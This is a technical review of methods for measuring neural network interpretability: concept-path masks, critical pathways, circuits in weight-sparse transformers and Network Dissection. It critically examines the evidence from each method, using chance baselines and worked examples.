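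The 2020 ranking may still be sound despite these problems. The fluctuations are small, about one percentage point of path similarity in VGG16, and may have contributed little to the scores. The compression works against VGG16, which had the highest usage rates, and in favour of ResNet50, which had the lowest. VGG16 came first anyway, which supports the ranking. Unequal mask sizes could have shifted the scores in either direction. Settling the question would require correcting each pair's similarity for chance, layer by layer, and recalculating the variance.

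### Do related concepts share more?

For the hypothesis to be useful, related concepts have to share more of the network than unrelated ones. Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026), in *Routing the Lottery*, tested this with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Their masks apply to individual weights, not units, and shape the network during training rather than describing a trained one. For each class, the algorithm briefly trains a randomly initialised network on that class's images, removes the smallest weights and resets the others to their starting values. It repeats this until the mask is sparse enough. The ten subnetworks then train together, each on its own class, sharing the weights that their masks have in common.

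The average similarity between two classes' masks fell from about 0.86 in the shallow layers to about 0.31 in the deep layers. In the deep layers, the masks for cats, dogs, horses and deer overlapped more with each other (0.33 to 0.36) than those of unrelated classes did (0.27 to 0.31). Vehicles formed a less clear group, apart from cars and trucks. Stefański and colleagues also compared the overlaps with WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy of meanings. For cats and deer, classes closer in WordNet had clearly more similar masks (rank correlations of 0.6 to 0.7), but the relationship was weaker for airplanes and trucks (0.2 to 0.3).

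The contrast between shallow and deep layers may have little to do with concepts, because random masks that kept 92% of the weights in shallow layers and 47% in deep ones would produce the same two averages. The comparison within the deep layers is better evidence. The algorithm prunes every class to the same overall sparsity, so the related classes can't have larger masks overall. However, the differences are small, and there are only ten classes.

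The experiment also shows that overlap depends on how strict the masks are. Similarity stayed low until the masks had removed 70% to 80% of the weights, then rose steeply while accuracy collapsed. Chance alone would have lowered it, since random masks that keep 20% of the weights have a similarity of 0.11 and stricter ones have less. Stefański and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks are forced onto the same weights and lose their specialisation. The match with WordNet also changed with pruning. In deep layers it improved until about 55% of the weights were gone, while in shallow and middle layers it peaked at 20% to 35%. So correcting for chance would not be enough to make four networks comparable if their masks were not equally strict.

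### Similarity by layer in the 2021 paper

In the conference version, Hu and colleagues report path similarity layer by layer, averaged over all pairs of classes. In VGG16, the similarity is above roughly 90% in the first seven layers and then falls. In ResNet50, it begins to fall in the fourth layer and is lowest between the 11th and 14th. In DARTS-Net it jumps up and down, and in DenseNet121 it is low everywhere.

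The 2021 paper concludes that the first seven layers of VGG16 extract low-level information, such as edges and colours, which all classes share. That is plausible, but random masks with a usage rate of 95% would also have a similarity of 90%. If nearly all units in these layers survive for every class, the masks overlap because they remove hardly anything. One could still say that the classes share the early layers, but the similarity would not be evidence that the units in them detect edges. The paper gives no usage rates, so the similarities can't be corrected for chance.

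The same uncertainty affects the explanation for the other three networks. Hu and colleagues believe that skip connections (shortcuts) bring high-level information forward into the middle or early layers, so the paths separate sooner. Lower usage rates in those layers would also lower the similarity. Both explanations could be true, but we would learn something about how the connections affect concepts only from the first.

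### Paths of classes that the network confuses

A second experiment in the 2021 paper comes closer to testing whether similar concepts share more units. Hu and colleagues collected images that a network misclassified and measured how similar the path of the correct class was to the path of the class the network had wrongly chosen. They compared this with the average similarity between the path of the correct class and the paths of all the remaining classes.

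In every case the wrongly chosen class was closer. The last column below gives the gap as a share of the largest possible gap. The calculation is similar to the correction for chance, but uses the average overlap of the remaining classes instead of random masks.

| Network, image collection | Similarity to the wrongly chosen class (%) | Similarity to the remaining classes (%) | Gap (points) | Share of the largest possible gap |
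|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ImageNet | 78.59 | 73.74 | 4.85 | 18% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 59.38 | 57.09 | 2.29 | 5% |
| DenseNet121, ImageNet | 53.35 | 51.41 | 1.94 | 4% |
| DARTS-Net, ImageNet | 60.02 | 52.97 | 7.05 | 15% |
| VGG16, Place365 | 81.87 | 78.75 | 3.12 | 15% |
| ResNet50, Place365 | 65.49 | 60.34 | 5.15 | 13% |
| DenseNet121, Place365 | 43.95 | 42.02 | 1.93 | 3% |
| DARTS-Net, Place365 | 61.96 | 55.97 | 5.99 | 14% |

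The gaps are negative in the published table, although according to the caption they are all greater than zero. This seems to be a mistake from subtracting in the wrong order, and the similarities themselves support the caption.

The gaps run from 1.9 to 7.1 points, and all eight are in the same direction. Since confused classes usually look alike, this is a sign that the masks pick up something about the classes. Some of the individual examples are convincing too. The paths closest to "bulbul", a songbird, belong to "coucal", "robin" and "jay". Others are odder, such as "military plane", whose three closest paths belong to "airliner", "crane" and "mosque".

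Hu and colleagues also use the result to explain why networks make mistakes, saying that misclassified images have a high probability of landing in a class whose path resembles that of the correct class. The table gives only average similarities, not probabilities, and a two-point gap between averages is compatible with many mistakes landing in classes with quite different paths. The table also doesn't show that the shared units cause the mistakes. Toy poodles look like miniature poodles, which would be enough to make the network confuse them and to make their paths similar. A stricter test would compare confused classes with classes that look just as similar but that the network rarely confuses. If the confused classes still shared more units, path similarity would explain something about the mistakes that visual similarity doesn't.

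The table also gives a rough test of the 2020 ranking if we count confused classes as similar, because it shows how far each network separates similar classes from the rest. DARTS-Net has the largest raw gap on both image collections. VGG16 leads on both when the gap is measured as a share of the largest possible gap, though on Place365 it is barely ahead of DARTS-Net and ResNet50. DenseNet121 comes last by either measure on both collections.

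### A different network comes last

This order differs from the one in 2020, when ResNet50 was last and Hu and colleagues blamed the additions in its residual blocks. In 2021 they wrote that the dense connections of DenseNet121 "severely" mix up information, and that the network is harder to disentangle than VGG16. They no longer singled out ResNet50 as the most entangled, and said its skip connections allow it to separate the classes before the last layer. The 2021 paper drops the interpretability score and doesn't rank the four networks by a single number or discuss why the earlier ranking no longer appears.

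Several things changed between the versions, so we can't tell what reversed the conclusion. The masks come from a different objective with different weights. Hu and colleagues also replaced the variance of similarities with layer-by-layer similarity and a hit-rate test, which measures whether a path responds to the right part of a composite image. ResNet50 might still rank last if someone calculated the 2020 score from the 2021 masks.

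The new verdict also relies on interpreting low overlap in two ways. Hu and colleagues take the falling similarity in the last layers of VGG16 as a sign that the network is separating the classes. In DenseNet121, where similarity is low in every layer, they take it together with the low hit rates as a sign that information is mixed up. Both interpretations may be right, since two paths can differ because each follows its own concept or because each is partly arbitrary. Low similarity therefore can't be evidence of separation until something else shows that the paths are related to their concepts.

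## Whether a learned mask describes the network

Concept paths describe a network only if the network uses the units on them to recognise the concept. An obvious test is to switch off all the other units and see whether the network still works. When Hu and colleagues did this with the masks from their 2021 paper, the networks worked much better than before. VGG16 classifies 71.6% of ImageNet images correctly with all its units on, and 99.9% when only the units on the path of the correct class are on.

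| Network | ImageNet, full (%) | ImageNet, masked (%) | Place365, full (%) | Place365, masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 71.6 | 99.9 | 55.4 | 99.3 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1 | 99.9 | 55.6 | 99.9 |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4 | 96.5 | 55.5 | 98.8 |
| DARTS-Net | 73.3 | 99.9 | 54.5 | 99.9 |

Hu and colleagues take the rise in accuracy as evidence that each path belongs to its class. But the full VGG16 gets 28.4% of the images wrong and the masked one 0.1%, so the masks correct at least 99.6% of the full network's mistakes. A good description of how VGG16 recognises pandas should also reproduce its mistakes with pandas. If the masked network makes hardly any of those mistakes, it must be computing something different from the full network.

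### Why masks raise accuracy

In this test, every image goes through the mask of its correct class, so the choice of mask reveals the answer. The network with the panda mask is tested only on panda images, so it would score 100% if it always answered "panda". The full network has to choose among 1,000 classes without that information.

The search for the panda mask makes this outcome likely, because it uses only pictures of pandas and the 2021 loss rewards a high panda score even on those that the full network gets wrong. (The 2020 loss compared the output with the full network's own output, mistakes included, so it gave less reason to correct them.)

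Suppose the last layer has two units. Unit A responds mainly to pandas and unit B mainly to tabby cats, and the network calculates

panda score = 2A − B,
tabby score = 2B − A.

| Image | A | B | Full network: panda, tabby | Only A on: panda, tabby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear picture of a panda | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8, 1.4 | 2, −1 |
| Clear picture of a tabby | 0.2 | 2 | −1.6, 3.8 | 0.4, −0.2 |

The full network misclassifies the panda as a tabby, and switching off B corrects this. But with B off, the network also classifies the tabby as a panda. This error wouldn't show up in the accuracy test for the panda mask, which contains no tabbies.

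Hu and colleagues concede that a masked network can output its class whatever image it gets. The 2020 interpretability score has the same weakness if the accuracy used to compute it was also measured only on each concept's own images, because a path that always led to the same answer would then have counted as perfectly accurate.

### The hit-rate test

To test whether the masks distinguish their classes from others, Hu and colleagues combined four images with randomly chosen labels into one picture, such as a goldfish, a damselfly, a mobile phone and a chain-link fence. They ran the picture through the network with the mask of one of the four classes, enlarged each layer's feature maps to the size of the picture and marked the 5% of pixels with the highest activation. The hit rate is the share of marked pixels that lie on the image of the mask's class. They repeated this 1,000 times and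 averaged the hit rates for each layer.

In VGG16 the hit rate starts to rise in the 8th layer and is highest in the last two. In ResNet50 it peaks in the 16th of 17 layers and is also high in the 12th to 14th. DARTS-Net has high rates in the 12th and 15th layers on ImageNet but does poorly on Place365. Hu and colleagues suspect this is because the search for its architecture used CIFAR-10, whose classes are much more like ImageNet's than like scenes. In DenseNet121 the rate rises gradually but stays low in every layer.

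They publish the rates as curves and give no baseline. They say running the test on a full network would make no sense, because its feature maps are the same whichever of the four classes one asks about. But because the maps are the same, we can work out the baseline. The four images' shares of the marked pixels add up to 100%, so an image chosen at random gets 25% on average. A mask unrelated to the class would also average 25%.

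A hit rate well above 25% rules out an arbitrary mask. The units that remain on must respond more to goldfish than to phones or fences. This is evidence that the paths relate to their concepts, at least in the layers with high rates.

A high hit rate doesn't rule out that the mask pushes every input towards its class, though. In the example with two units, the panda mask keeps unit A, which is five times as active on the panda as on the tabby. If we put the two animals in one picture, most of the activity will be on the panda and the hit rate will be high. But the same masked network still classifies a tabby on its own as a panda. The hit rate misses this because it only measures where the remaining units are active, not which class the network predicts.

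The test is also rather easy, since four classes drawn at random from 1,000 will seldom include two similar ones, such as two breeds of poodle. It leaves out the units that the mask removed, which may respond to goldfish just as strongly. In the deepest layers, the location of the activity is a little uncertain. Each position in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 depends on a 196 by 196 pixel patch of a 224 by 224 picture, so activity over the goldfish may partly come from its neighbours.

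### Testing one class against the rest

A more direct test is to show the masked network images of other classes and count how often it wrongly accepts them. Yu, Qin and Chen (2018) did this in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* for a VGG16 network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

They chose the units by formula instead of learning a mask. For each filter, they multiplied its average activation on images of the class by how strongly the class score responds to a small change in that activation. In each of the last six convolutional layers, they kept the 10% of filters with the highest product, or 52 of 512. They kept every filter in the first seven layers, so a path still contains about 35% of all channels. They set the constant terms in the output layer to zero and did not retrain the network. Keeping fewer than 10% could make accuracy collapse.

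On average, the path of a class accepted 98.6% of the images that showed the class (true positives) and 11.0% of those that didn't (false positives). The lowest true positive rate was 95%, for cats. False positive rates ranged from 9.1% for dogs to 12.6% for cars.

These paths don't accept every image, or the false positive rate would be 100%. But 11% is a lot when most images belong to other classes. The CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images per class, so an average path would accept 986 images of its own class and 990 of the 9,000 others. About half of the images it accepted would belong to other classes. With the same rates and 1,000 classes of equal size, more than 99% would.

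A full VGG16 network typically reaches about 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so its average true positive rate is also about 93%. Its false positive rate would be about 0.8%, because each misclassified image counts as a false positive for only one of the nine other classes. If the network that Yu and colleagues used was typical, its paths accept more images of every kind than the full network does. This is the same bias that the masks in the example have, but much weaker.

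Someone could run the same test on the 2021 masks by applying each mask to images of the other 999 classes. If the panda mask made VGG16 classify most of those images as pandas, the mask's 99.9% accuracy would be very weak evidence of how VGG16 recognises pandas.

### Masks that wake silent units

A mask can misrepresent a network even if it preserves the network's response exactly. *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh et al., 2021) shows this with units whose activation on an image is zero.

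Removing one unit can activate another. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b from the activations a and b of two earlier units and replaces negative results with zero. If a and b are both 1, the result is −1, so the unit outputs zero. If a mask removes the unit that supplies b, the unit outputs 2, and the mask may keep it because the network's output now depends on it. The resulting path then includes a unit that contributed nothing when the full network processed the image.

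Khakzar and colleagues built an algorithm that deliberately looks for bad paths. It repeatedly estimates how much each unit matters to the response and removes the least important active unit, until only a tenth of the units remain. Because it never removes a silent unit, more and more of the silent units become active and join the path. On 1,000 ImageNet images in VGG-16, about 69% of the units on the final paths had been silent in the full network. The paths still met the formal goal of pruning, which is to keep the response the same with few units.

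Nobody would use this algorithm in practice, but the method Wang and colleagues used for single images in 2018 has the same problem to a lesser degree. About 8% of the units on its paths had been inactive in the full network when the gates started at 1, as in the original study. The paths matched the full network's active units less closely when Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values between 0 and 1.

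They propose choosing units by their contribution to the response instead. One version multiplies a unit's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the response changes with the activation. This estimates how removing the unit would change the response. Another version averages the gradient over 50 steps as the activation rises from zero to its actual value. By definition, both versions give silent units a contribution of zero, so the paths can't include any. The absence of silent units therefore isn't evidence that these paths are better.

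Khakzar and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They restricted VGG-16 to 2% of its units and generated the image that maximised the response. For a picture of figs, the paths chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while the pruned paths produced something like noise, except when the gates had started at 1.

Khakzar and colleagues also used their paths to determine which pixels mattered most, removed those pixels from the training images and retrained the network. A larger fall in accuracy means the pixels were better chosen. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve was 0.574 when they calculated contributions for units and 0.741 when they calculated them for pixels directly. This supports the paths chosen by contribution, but they didn't test pruned paths this way, so the result doesn't show that pruned paths are worse.

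The results raise doubts about the masks of Hu and colleagues but do not refute them. Their gates start at random values, which is the worse of the two conditions. However, the 2020 loss penalises any change in the activations of the inner layers, including a silent unit becoming active. A mask for a class also has to work on hundreds of images, while Khakzar's masks had to work on only one. A simple check would be to count the units on a class's path that are silent in the full network on images of that class.

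### Masks on untrained networks

If a search for masks also succeeds in an untrained network, which has learned nothing about pandas, its success in a trained network may be due more to the search than to anything the network has learned.

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, showed how much a search can achieve by itself. They gave a network fixed random weights and assigned each weight a score. The network used only the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Training changed only the scores, so it could only affect which random weights were kept. In a Wide ResNet-50, which has more channels than a ResNet-50, they found a subnetwork that is smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and classifies ImageNet as accurately.

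The proposed explanation is the number of possible subnetworks. Even 40 weights allow 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion. If only one in a billion worked, about a thousand would still work. Real networks have millions of weights. *Slot Machines* (2021) reports a similar result for a search that picks one of several random values for each connection instead of keeping or dropping a single value. With two values per connection, a small network recognised 97.0% of handwritten digits.

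These searches choose weights, and concept paths consist of units, so the results don't carry over directly. The convolutional layers of VGG16 have about 14.7 million weights but only 4,224 channels, so a search over channels has far fewer possible masks to choose from. But the task is also far easier, because a panda mask only has to make the network answer "panda" for pandas, while the masks in the random networks had to distinguish 1,000 classes. It seems quite possible that a search could find such a mask in an untrained VGG16, though the 2021 paper doesn't report an attempt.

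Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, did include this control. They used BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) and processes these lists in a stack of layers (the encoder). They learned masks over its neurons for labelling parts of speech, working out which words in a sentence depend on which, and recognising names. With each mask, they trained a small classifier on the masked model's output. They did this for the trained model, a model with a random encoder but trained embeddings, and a model in which both were random.

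| Task | Trained model (%) | Random encoder (%) | Random encoder and embeddings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Dependencies between words | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

For parts of speech, the trained encoder reaches 93.4% and a random encoder reaches 87.5%, so training adds only about 6 points. Most words have the same part of speech nearly everywhere, so their embeddings are almost enough to identify it. For dependencies, training adds 33 points to reach 86.9%, and that gain is much better evidence of what the encoder has learned than the final score alone.

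Cao and colleagues also compared masks with the usual kind of probe, a small neural network trained on the model's output. They conclude that masks are better at finding what a model has learned and worse at learning the task themselves. The first claim holds for all three tasks, by 3 to 10 points. The second rests mostly on the result for names with everything random, where the mask reached 30.8% and the ordinary probe 53.3%. In the other five comparisons on random models, the two were within 3 points, and sometimes the mask scored higher.

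Their most useful result for usage rates is that the masks kept weights concentrated in certain layers of the trained model, but spread evenly over all layers of the model with a random encoder. In the trained model, these layers were lowest for parts of speech, higher for dependencies and highest for names. This pattern must come from training and not from the search. Hu and colleagues could check the falling usage rates reported in 2020 in the same way. If the rates also fell from the first layers to the last in an untrained VGG16, the fall would reflect the widths of the layers or the design of the loss, and not what the network had learned.

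Researchers don't always run this control with the method, which is still in use. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), for example, uses the same objective to look for subnetworks in a transformer.

### Circuit size in language models

Some researchers now use the size of what remains after masking as a measure of interpretability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They hypothesized that such models use a smaller part of the network, or circuit, for each task than ordinary "dense" models do.

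The models learned to continue Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string with the same quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. In another, it has to close a list with the right number of brackets, one or two.

To find the circuit for a task, they gave each node of the network a gate. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head (a component that copies information from earlier words), or a point where a component reads from or writes to the running total that passes through the model. The gates are always fully open or fully closed during the search, unlike those of Hu and colleagues. Gradient descent adjusts an underlying number that controls each gate to lower the sum of the task loss and a penalty on open gates. A closed gate fixes its node at the node's average activation over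 the training data, rather than at zero.

A circuit's size is its number of edges, which are the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. The interpretability measure is the geometric mean of this number over the 20 tasks, and lower is better.

This design avoids several problems of the image masks. Each test batch contains examples of both answers, so a circuit can't succeed by always choosing double quotes. That would give a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69, while the target is 0.15. All circuits must meet this target, so the researchers compare the sizes of circuits that perform equally well. For every combination of model and task, an automatic search tries 256 settings, including different penalty weights. With the image masks, Hu and colleagues set the penalty for each network and let performance vary. The measure also counts edges without dividing by the model's size, so a larger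 denominator doesn't affect the result for a wider model.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

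Part of the 16-fold difference comes from counting edges. If a neuron in a dense model reads from five channels and writes to five, it has ten edges in the circuit, because hardly any weight is zero. A neuron in a sparse model might be connected to only two of the same ten channels, so the sparse circuit would have fewer edges even if both circuits had the same nodes. Fewer edges make the connections easier to trace, but they don't mean that the sparse model uses fewer units for a task.

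The measured circuit size also depends on the search method. When Gao and colleagues selected nodes by a gradient-based estimate of importance instead of learning the gates, they got much larger circuits at every target loss. The learned gates also left some superfluous nodes, which the researchers removed by hand when they studied individual circuits. The edge count is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient circuit. If the search works better in sparse models than in dense ones, comparing their edge counts exaggerates the difference between them.

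### Are the small circuits faithful?

A circuit that can perform a task on its own may not be the one the full model uses. Gao and colleagues therefore also removed only the circuit, leaving the rest of the model on, and performance on the tasks collapsed. This test would reveal whether the full model could do the task by another route. Hu and colleagues could apply it to concept paths by switching off the panda path and checking whether VGG16 can still recognise pandas. However, where nearly every class uses nearly every unit, removing one path would also destroy recognition of the other classes.

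The predictions that came from studying circuits by hand are even more convincing. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits. The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

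In the circuit for brackets, the model detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text. A high average indicates that the list is nested and needs two closing brackets. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model omit the second bracket. The full model, and not just the circuit, made this mistake. Placing unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list could also make the model add a bracket. The masks of VGG16 remove the full network's mistakes, whereas this circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had yet seen. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists, so they may well use a similar method.

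Gao and colleagues nevertheless acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful, meaning that they don't fully reflect what the model computes. Their standard for faithfulness is causal scrubbing, which has two requirements. If two activations of a node are equivalent according to an explanation, swapping them should make no difference. If a node is irrelevant according to the explanation, replacing its value with any value it takes on other inputs should also make no difference. The circuits meet the first requirement on only some tasks. Fixing a node at its average is a weaker test than the second requirement, because a circuit might depend on the node staying near that value. In early experiments, the researchers found the full requirement much harder to satisfy. They argue that fixing nodes at their average will make a circuit look worse more often than better, which is plausible,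 but they didn't measure it.

They also had a reason not to use activation patching, another common test, which replaces a node's activation with the one from a paired example. In one task, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both examples in a pair use the same variable name, so patching doesn't change the nodes that carry the name, and the test misses them. Patching gave better scores in early experiments, but the resulting circuits left out part of what the model was doing.

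The bracket circuit also shows that one model can have at least two reasonable circuits of different sizes for the same task. Two successive attention layers in the circuit do almost the same work. The researchers chose to delete the later one and strengthen the signal from the earlier one to compensate, which gave them a simpler circuit. To check that the later layer was redundant, they replaced its contribution to the signal with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's. This raised the model's loss by 0.0007 per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero. They warn that careless rescaling of this kind can hide superposition.

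A circuit for one task doesn't explain everything its parts do. The quotation circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its four main components to the rest of the model. Across the whole training data, only some of the nodes keep the meaning they have in the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether single weights can be explained without first choosing a task. It studies a sparse model of the same kind, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and an ordinary dense language model for comparison. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of the dense models. This supports the claim that sparse models are easier to interpret, and it doesn't depend on finding the smallest circuit. It doesn't test whether the circuits are faithful or unique,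 because the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Both results concern models built to be readable. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems. To learn about an existing dense model, they trained a sparse one alongside it, with simple translations between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect. If this worked more generally, researchers could use a small circuit in a sparse model to explain a dense network, and test the explanation by intervening on the dense network.

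## Counting units that match labelled concepts

Matching units to labelled images needs no search, whereas the sizes of learned masks and circuits depend on the search that produces them. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version of this method in *Network Dissection*. They measured a layer's interpretability by the number of concepts with a matching unit, and used this number to compare architectures.

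### How Network Dissection works

The method needs images with labels that show where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

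Bau and colleagues run all the images through a trained network and set each unit's threshold to the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. They then enlarge the unit's feature maps to the size of the images, and the pixels above the threshold form the unit's active region.

The score for a unit and a concept is the Jaccard coefficient of the pixels where the unit is active and the pixels that show the concept, counted over many images. Image researchers call this intersection over union (IoU). Suppose that in one image a unit is active on 30 pixels, a lamp covers 60, and the two regions share 25. In a second image, the unit is active on 20 pixels, but there is no lamp. Across both images, the unit is active on 50 pixels, lamps cover 60, and 25 pixels are in both groups. The IoU is 25 / (50 + 60 − 25), or about 0.29.

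A unit is a detector for a concept if its IoU is above 0.04. If it passes for several concepts, only the one with the highest score counts. The method then counts the detectors in a layer and the unique concepts they detect. If three units match "lamp" and one matches "car", the layer has four detectors and two unique concepts. Bau and colleagues use the number of unique concepts as their measure of interpretability.

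The number of detectors can be much larger than the number of unique concepts they detect. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, applied the method to the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on the Places365 scene collection (which Hu and colleagues call Place365). Of the layer's 512 units, 414 were detectors, but they detected only 204 unique concepts. That is about two units per matched concept, or 0.4% of the layer's width.

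This share is far smaller than the 12% to 22% of channels on the paths Wang and colleagues found for single images, but it doesn't show that units are selective. Each unit gets only one label, so the count leaves out any sharing between concepts. Bau and colleagues show a unit in GoogLeNet, another image classifier, that responds to both horses and dogs but would count for only one of them.

### What the thresholds do

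The threshold of 0.5% limits how high the IoU can be. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and a unit's active region lies entirely inside it, the IoU is only 0.5 / 10, or 0.05, just above the cut-off. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the IoU could be as high as 1.

Chance gives much lower scores. If a unit is active on a random 0.5% of the pixels, the expected IoU follows from the same formula as the chance overlap of two concept paths, and it can't exceed 0.005 for a concept of any size. The cut-off of 0.04 is therefore at least eight times the chance level. (These limits are approximate, because Bau and colleagues calculate the IoU only on images that have labels of the relevant category.)

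In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the study, Zhou, Bau and colleagues varied the active share in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 0.25% to 4%. With larger shares, more units got general labels such as colours and textures. At 0.5%, one unit matched paintings and another matched horses, but at a larger share both matched "brown" best.

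The activation threshold partly decides which kind of concept gets the best score, because it limits the IoU each concept can reach. Every pixel has one of eleven colour labels, so each colour covers about 9% of the pixels on average. If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels, its IoU with a colour of that size can't exceed 0.055, but at 4% it can reach 0.44. For an object that covers 0.5% of the pixels, the same increase lowers the highest possible IoU from 1 to 0.125. Zhou and colleagues prefer the strict threshold because it shows what specific things a unit responds to most strongly. This is sensible, but the label "horse" then leaves out the unit's weaker response to other brown things.

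The number of detectors also depends on the IoU cut-off. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number in every network but not how the networks rank. *Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) proposes a measure of diversity that needs no cut-off. The measure is the average distance from each concept to the nearest unit, with both placed in a space where words with similar meanings are close together. This distance was 0.38 for a well-trained ResNet-18 and 0.47 for one that had learned almost nothing because its learning rate was too high. But adding units can shorten the distance and can't lengthen it, so this measure also tends to favour wide layers.

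Bau and colleagues also checked whether people agree with the labels by showing raters 15 images with a unit's most active patches highlighted and asking whether a phrase described most of them. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, 194 of the 256 units had a human-written description that raters confirmed. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the Network Dissection labels and 82% of the human ones, partly because Broden has few words for simple visual patterns. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this kind of check can pass labels that are too general. For example, if a unit responds only to dogs, all its highlighted patches also fit the label "animal".

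### Rotating the layer

Network Dissection examines units one at a time, which makes sense only if single units have a special relationship to concepts. Earlier research had suggested that random combinations of units are just as easy to interpret as single units. Bau and colleagues tested this on the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, an earlier collection with 205 types of scene.

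Bau and colleagues replaced the layer's 256 units with 256 weighted sums of all the units, with weights set by a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, because the next layer could undo it and the network's answers would stay the same. Yet the sums matched 80% fewer unique concepts than the original units. When Bau and colleagues rotated the layer gradually, the number of unique concepts fell further as the rotation increased.

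Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both. They also showed that a network can learn from a rotated layer. They froze the convolutional layers of the Places365 network, whose accuracy was 50.3%, and retrained the layers after them. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

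This is good evidence that training aligns concepts with single units to some degree. It also means that a count of detectors doesn't measure how much a layer has learned about the concepts, because the rotated layer contains the same information.

The number of concepts that remain after a random rotation is a useful baseline. If a layer has 100 unique concepts and a random rotation leaves 20, we can expect about 20 even without alignment between concepts and units. This baseline may differ between architectures, so comparisons between them should include it, but Bau and Zhou report rotations only for AlexNet.

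Random combinations of units match labelled concepts worse than single units do, but other combinations can be better. Doumanoglou and colleagues looked for directions, which are weighted sums of a layer's units. A small patch of an image belongs to a direction's group if its weighted sum exceeds that direction's threshold. Their algorithm learns the directions without labels. It favours solutions that put each patch in few groups, and it penalises groups that contain almost no patches or almost all of them. It also requires the network's predictions to be uncertain when every weighted sum is at its threshold. They then use Network Dissection to label the directions as if they were units.

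The table shows results for ResNet18, with ranges for two versions of the algorithm. Principal components are a standard set of directions, ordered by how much the layer's activity varies along each one.

| What Network Dissection labelled | Detectors | Unique concepts | Detectors per concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 units | 414 | 204 | 2.0 |
| 512 principal components | 180 | 63 | 2.9 |
| 384 learned directions | 303–307 | 194–197 | 1.5–1.6 |
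| 512 learned directions | 407 | 264–269 | 1.5 |

The 512 learned directions match about 30% more concepts than the 512 units, and 384 directions match almost as many as all the units. Counting units therefore underestimates how many concepts one can read separately from the layer. However, the learned directions had an advantage because the algorithm learned them on Broden's images, though without the labels, while the units come from training on Places365.

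### Widening a layer

Bau and colleagues tested whether a layer with more units detects more concepts or has more detectors for each concept. They widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units and trained the network on Places365. Its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than the standard AlexNet's, but it had many more detectors, which covered many more unique concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique concepts.

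They suggest the limit may exist because AlexNet can't separate more concepts, or because no further concepts would help it classify scenes. Another possible reason is that Broden has no labels for what the extra units detect.

In the wider network, Bau and colleagues also removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, averaged each unit's activation over the whole image and calculated the class scores directly from these averages. This could itself encourage units to become detectors, because each one now contributes directly to the scores. They compared the network with the standard AlexNet, not with a 256-unit network that had the same new ending, so we can't tell how much of the first increase came from width. In the extended study, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of the earlier convolutional layers, except the first. The number of unique concepts rose in those layers too, which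 makes it more likely that width matters.

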